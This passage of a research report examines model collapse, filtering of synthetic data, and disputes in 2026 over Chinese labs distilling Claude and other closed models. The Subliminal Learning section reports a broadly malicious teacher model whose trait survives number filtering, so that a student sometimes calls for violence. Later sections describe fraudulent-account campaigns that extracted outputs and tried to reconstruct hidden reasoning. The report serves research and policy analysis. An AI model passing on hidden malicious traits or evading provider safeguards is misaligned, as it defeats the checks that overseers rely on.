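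The result also depends on the synthetic data being wrong in a fixed way that nobody corrects. Dohmatob and colleagues count any training data as synthetic if it comes from a different distribution than the test data. By that standard, much human writing on the web would be synthetic for a model tested on medical questions. In their experiment with a GPT-2 model on children's stories, synthetic text slowed improvement. They expected improvement to plateau with more data but hadn't yet seen that happen.

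This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether error grows without limit over generations. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows forever, lost variety, lost rare cases and a flattened scaling curve. In one experiment with generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

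Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. They expect models to lose some rare cases, though they can't say how many or how fast, and they think scaling curves may change. Schaeffer also co-wrote both accumulation studies, so this assessment of them isn't independent. The conclusion still supports Lambert on catastrophic collapse, but it gives him less support on rare cases, which are easy to miss in an average loss.

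### A filter needs to know something the model doesn't

Lambert relies most heavily on filtering, and some of the best evidence for it comes from researchers who also worked on *Strong Model Collapse*. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, which they could check. Its top answer was within 1% of the truth 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60.4% of the time, but the one it rated most probable was that close only 19.2% of the time, so the model's own probabilities were a poor way to pick out its good answers.

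Training a new model on 10 million unfiltered answers gave a worse model than the one that had written them. With a perfect checker selecting the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. An imperfect checker can work too. Suppose the generator is wrong with probability p, and the checker keeps a fraction φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones. For a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, training succeeds when right answers outnumber wrong ones among those kept:

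(1 − p) · φ > p · ψ, or p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

If a checker keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, at least half of the answers it keeps will therefore be right as long as the generator is wrong no more than 75% of the time.

News summaries are harder to check. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a set of human-written summaries, then used it to summarise all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of Llama 2's summaries that best matched the human ones beat a model trained on the entire human set. This selection required the human summaries, so the result doesn't show that developers can do without them. When the stronger Llama 3 selected the summaries, the results were about as good as with random selection. Llama 2's own selections worked better than Llama 3's, probably because they were easier to learn from. The claim that filtering prevents collapse is therefore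 too strong as a general rule. It holds best in maths and code, where a program can check the answer, while in other areas a stronger model isn't necessarily a better filter.

Filtering for quality can also remove unusual material, particularly if the filter keeps the text to which a model assigns the highest probability. Developers can select for variety instead. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that selecting training images by entropy, a measure of how spread out the data is, improves both image quality and the model's ability to produce new images.

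### Synthetic text in pretraining

The largest direct test of mixtures in this report is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025). They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model either to rewrite web pages or to write new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. They compared models trained on each mixture with models trained on ordinary web text, measuring their loss on other English text.

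| Share of synthetic data | Rewritten web pages | New textbooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | No better than web text | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds | Better | Worse |
| One third | Better; same loss with 5–10 times less training at large data budgets | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Rewritten text keeps much of what people wrote, which may be why training data can include a larger share of it. The textbooks keep only topics from the original pages, and Kang and colleagues say that mixtures containing them show patterns that collapse theory predicts. The researchers also found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data.

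This is good evidence for Lambert's claim that synthetic data can help at scale, but the web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which labs already do in other ways. The study also covers only one generation of synthetic data, and the textbook mixture's advantage appeared to shrink in larger models.

Kazdan and colleagues found that adding any synthetic data made models worse when real data was plentiful. Their results probably differ from Kang and colleagues' because the synthetic text came from a different kind of source. In most collapse experiments, the generator has learned only from data its successor already has, so it can add errors but little new information. Kang and colleagues used a generator trained separately on other data. Developers who distill a stronger model, or check answers by running code, also bring in information the student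 lacks. This is the best reason to doubt that the collapse experiments describe their work, and it matters more than the amount of filtering.

### Harms that filtering misses

A model that avoids collapse can still pick up other problems from its training data, such as becoming too similar to other models. If many companies train on text from the same few teachers, each student may score well while all of them come to write and reason alike. Lambert's advice to use varied teachers broadens each student, but it won't prevent this similarity if everyone picks the same set. A filter that judges one answer at a time can't detect the similarity, and a judge that many companies share could increase it. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little research exists on the long-term effects of models training on each other's data.

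A model can also inherit its teacher's biases. A filter with the same political slant or false belief as the teacher won't remove the answers that pass it on. Human checks or a filter with different biases can help, but making the same filter stricter won't.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) describe the hardest case for filtering in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded anything that wasn't in a strict number format. After training on those numbers, another copy of the same model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the numbers came from a model that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model trained on the rest still sometimes called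 for violence in answer to unrelated questions.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. When two models share a starting point, a small training step that makes the student imitate the teacher on any input also tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved. This can happen even when the numbers mean nothing to a reader.

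This makes distillation within a lab riskier in one respect than distilling a competitor's model. A lab that distills its own specialists into a student with the same starting point meets the condition for this kind of transfer, while a lab that trains a Qwen model on Claude's text probably doesn't. Filtering the text can't remove the trait, because the trait doesn't appear in the content. The lab would have to test the teacher and the student for the trait, or use a teacher from a different model family.

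## May developers train on closed models' outputs, and how much do they gain?

Companies that sell access to closed models generally forbid customers from using the outputs to build competitors. OpenAI's policies prohibit using them to "develop models that compete with OpenAI", as Cheung quotes in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Data Leverage's *Live by the free-content-for-training sword* points out that Anthropic and Google also restrict what customers may do with outputs. These terms are contracts, so they bind whoever accepts them. Someone who downloads a public dataset of GPT-4's answers may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

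Lambert recalls that American academics and open developers worried a great deal about these clauses in 2022 and 2023 because they feared losing access to the best models. By June 2024 he thought most people had accepted that small developers would train on closed models' outputs. Before the accusations against Chinese labs, he knew of only one prominent case of a company restricting a corporate customer's accounts.

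Large companies were more careful than small ones about using closed models. Nous Research, a small open developer, relied heavily on closed models such as GPT-4 to train its Llama 3 Hermes model, while NVIDIA used only its own models and others with permissive licences, such as Mistral's. Lambert also claimed, without naming examples, that many of the clauses came from the models' training-data suppliers, which needed to protect their business from synthetic data.

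Some large American companies have been less cautious. In court in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI. Musk replied that AI companies generally distill each other and, when asked if that meant yes, said "Partly."

### Anthropic's accusation

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It identified the labs mainly from its own records, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. The last column of the table uses Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

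| Lab | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Tokens (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, censorship-safe answers | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130–325 |

Lambert rounded the total for Moonshot and MiniMax to 150–400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's SFT dataset had 20 billion, and he thought a dataset ten times that size would be very reasonable, so the two labs had collected enough to make a real difference to a model's post-training. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. He expected its share to have a negligible effect on its next model and guessed that a small team had been experimenting.

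The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an exchange. A coding agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task, and each request repeats much of the earlier conversation. If Anthropic counted every request, most of those tokens could be text the lab had already sent or received, and the amount of new text from Claude would be much smaller. On the other hand, Anthropic was able to count only the accounts it found, and only for its own models.

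When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests the company cared a lot about having the newest teacher. This is in slight tension with Lambert's later point that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, though MiniMax may have only wanted to test the new model.

### How much did the labs gain?

In February, Lambert concluded that Anthropic was right to be concerned, but he wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in the Chinese labs' post-training. His main reason was that most of the compute in reinforcement learning (RL) goes to generating answers, and the model being trained has to generate them itself, so a lab can't get that part from Anthropic. In *Open models recap*, a July podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, he estimated that a first batch of outside examples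 gains a lab entering a new field "a few months on a specific domain".

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson argued the opposite, that distillation has become more valuable as RL has grown, because Chinese labs can use leading American models as teachers rather than building RL environments from scratch. Lambert took this to mean that the labs were using models such as Claude Fable 5 to grade the student model's attempts during RL. He replied that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them this way would be "insanely expensive" and slow, and might not work better than a grader the lab built itself.

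Cost is less of an obstacle than Lambert suggests. Thompson puts the price of OpenAI's Sol model at $5 per million input tokens. Having Sol read 30 million attempts would therefore cost $3 million in input if each were 20,000 tokens long, or $15 million at 100,000 tokens each. A lab training one of the world's largest models could probably afford that. Lambert's objection about speed is stronger, and Anthropic's published numbers also support his position. DeepSeek was the only one of the three that Anthropic reported using Claude as a grader, and its 150,000 exchanges were far too few to grade a large run.

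But a closed model can help with RL by writing tasks rather than grading answers. Anthropic reported that labs also use Claude to write tens of thousands of RL tasks. The student still answers those tasks itself, so the training still uses the student's own text. Lambert himself considers hard, well-designed tasks one of the scarcest ingredients in current training. His reply to Thompson doesn't address this use of closed models, so RL is a weaker reason for playing down distillation than he suggests.

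DeepSeek's own research supports him better. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, from a base model with RL alone, without a first batch of reasoning traces. It learned to reason, though its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. A first batch from a stronger model therefore saves time and computing but isn't essential, at least in fields such as maths where a program can check the answers.

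Kevin Xu, an investor and friend of Lambert's who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, also thinks the effect is limited. In his newsletter, Interconnected, he argues that labs distill mainly because they lack good data. China had no real equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write training examples, and independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax couldn't draw on a parent company's data as Alibaba's lab could. Xu expects cutting off distillation would set them back only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking equipment.

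Xu's explanation fitted the three labs that Anthropic named in February, but it fits Alibaba's Qwen lab less well. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June that the largest distillation campaign it knew of was Qwen's. So a lab with a rich parent company apparently wanted Claude's outputs too.

### The case that distillation matters more

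The strongest official claims came in September from the NSA, CISA and FBI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of running such campaigns and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They said it had considerably shortened development times and cut costs.

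The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much their models improved. Their account of DeepSeek is also hard to follow in part, because they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, yet both came out more than six months after the original R1. Those two could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models, while older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have contributed to R1.

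The agencies also contradict Lambert on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. They say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Lambert had written that month in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher, given the timing. Anthropic had made Fable 5 generally available only about five weeks before K3 came out. That is very little time to influence a model of K3's size, but SFT and RL come late in training, so Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data then. The agencies probably know more than Lambert about whether Moonshot collected the data, but they published nothing that shows how much it improved K3.

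Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, examined dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found a deliberate effort to copy American models' reasoning, some of it by researchers linked to the military. In one study he cites, a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 to answer that OpenAI had created it. Lambert agrees that such answers come from SFT on other models' text. But a model can pick up a name from a fairly small amount of text, so such answers are weak evidence of its abilities. Cheung concludes that distillation is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

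Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser who wants sanctions, makes a similar concession. He credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in RL and thinks stopping the campaigns would slow Chinese progress without halting it. His view of how much developers gain is closer to Lambert's than to the security agencies', though he and Lambert want different policies.

Nobody has published an experiment that would settle how much developers gain from training on closed models' outputs. Researchers would have to run SFT on two copies of the same base model, one with a closed model's reasoning traces and the other with an open model's, and then put both through the same RL. Brand doubts that any lab will publish this, because the lab would have to reveal how it got the closed model's traces. Lambert says he doesn't know whether such traces would make Olmo smarter, even if he had them.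 His uncertainty is a good reason to distrust confident claims about large gains, but it also limits how confident he can be that the gains are small.

### Is it theft?

Officials and AI companies often describe the campaigns as theft. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), Sokhansanj finds that no kind of intellectual property fits well. Copyright requires a human author, so a company doesn't own the copyright in its model's answers. Distillation doesn't copy the model's code or, in itself, use a patented method. The answers aren't trade secrets either, because anyone with an account can get them.

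Fedasiuk thinks trade secret law does fit. In his view, the secret is a model's behaviour across millions of conversations, which customers can access only through paid accounts with usage limits. There is some precedent in *Compulife v. Newman*, where a US appeals court let a trade secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes go ahead, although each quote was public. Sokhansanj considers that case too different because it involved a company's private database and allegations of copied code.

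Sokhansanj accepts that the argument would change if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but he wrote in July that there was no evidence they had. Lambert believes they have, and that this reasoning is what makes the data useful for SFT. Anthropic's February post reported only that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. If Lambert is right, the closed-model companies have a better legal case than Sokhansanj allows.

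Breaking a website's terms isn't usually a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal hacking law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. Sokhansanj thinks that using false identities to return after a company has closed an account could break that law. He therefore wants the government to pursue fraudulent access and leave the training itself alone. Fedasiuk makes the same distinction.

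### "Distillation attacks"

Lambert had argued for much the same distinction in May in *The distillation panic*, on Interconnects. He called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" and preferred "jailbreaking" or "abuse", because the wrongdoing is in how some labs get access. He feared politicians would come to associate an ordinary research method with crime.

He also showed how hard it would be to write a rule. A researcher might use GPT to create examples for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, run that model on a huge collection of documents, and train a new language model on the result. Lambert asks whether the new model has been distilled from GPT. A broad rule might cover it, although it may never have seen an answer that GPT wrote.

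His larger worry was that Congress would make it risky for Americans to use Chinese open-weight models. Academics and small companies depend on these models, and he estimated that building American replacements and getting people to use them would take more than six months. He expected Chinese labs to carry on regardless, so the rules would mostly hurt people in the US. Lambert has a paid role at Arcee, which gives him a stake in these rules. But Arcee could gain customers by replacing Chinese models, so this argument doesn't obviously serve its interests.

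Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the Chinese campaigns on national security grounds. It argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that foreign governments could put the copied abilities to military use. It adds that the campaigns weaken export controls on advanced chips by giving labs another way to catch up.

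Lambert's preferred wording doesn't address the concern about safeguards, because a distilled model could be dangerous however the lab got its data. But there is little evidence for this danger. Cheung describes a paper in which Chinese military researchers distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code almost as well. This shows military interest in distillation, but the model is old and the skill is modest. Sokhansanj proposes that the government's AI testing centre study whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities or strips out safeguards, and whether open-weight models already give attackers as much help.

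Lambert's and Anthropic's views on chips are closer than their dispute suggests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Lambert thinks distillation attracts Chinese labs because it gives them the benefit of computing they don't have. He considers distillation almost impossible to stop completely, and expects that restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

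Thompson instead wants a US law stating that collecting data to train models is fair use and barring terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. American open developers who obey the terms now train on the outputs of Chinese models that may themselves have been trained on outputs from Claude or GPT. His law would let them train on those models' outputs directly. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, liked that this addressed the hypocrisy of companies that train on other people's unlicensed work and then forbid others to train on theirs.

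Lambert likes Thompson's conclusion but rejects his argument about RL, which Lambert worries will encourage people who want a crackdown. Thompson's proposed law also has a practical problem, which Lambert's February post points to. A company that considers distillation an extreme risk can stop selling direct access to its best model and offer it only inside its own products. Lambert doubted in February that any leading lab would do this soon, but the law would give labs a new reason to, which could leave open developers with worse teacher models than they have now.

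### US policy at the end of 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the bill would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that extract American models' abilities, along with the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. A government committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and the president could impose financial sanctions. The bill would also create a public list of offenders.

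The White House issued a memorandum the next day, which Lambert mistakenly called an executive order. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the memorandum committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies and coordinating their defences. China rejected the allegations. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable 5, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*.

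In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not yet put any company on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, Hansen (2026) was still calling on Congress to pass the bill and the administration to use the list in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. As of early December, there was no public sign that either had happened.

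A second, milder bill appeared in October. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026) noted in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between open models. Lambert had raised this problem in May.

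So far, his fears for American researchers have come true only in part. The April bill is aimed at foreign companies, so an American academic who trains on Claude's answers wouldn't be its target. Putting a company on the Entity List doesn't stop Americans from using its models either. Zhipu is already on the list, yet Hugging Face used its GLM 5.2 in July to investigate a break-in. Financial sanctions could have a much wider effect, because American businesses might be afraid to deal with a sanctioned company.

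However, pressure on users of Chinese models is growing. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use them, including Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and recommended penalties for illicit extraction. They also warned American companies against relying on Chinese open-weight models, but admitted that the US had no alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.
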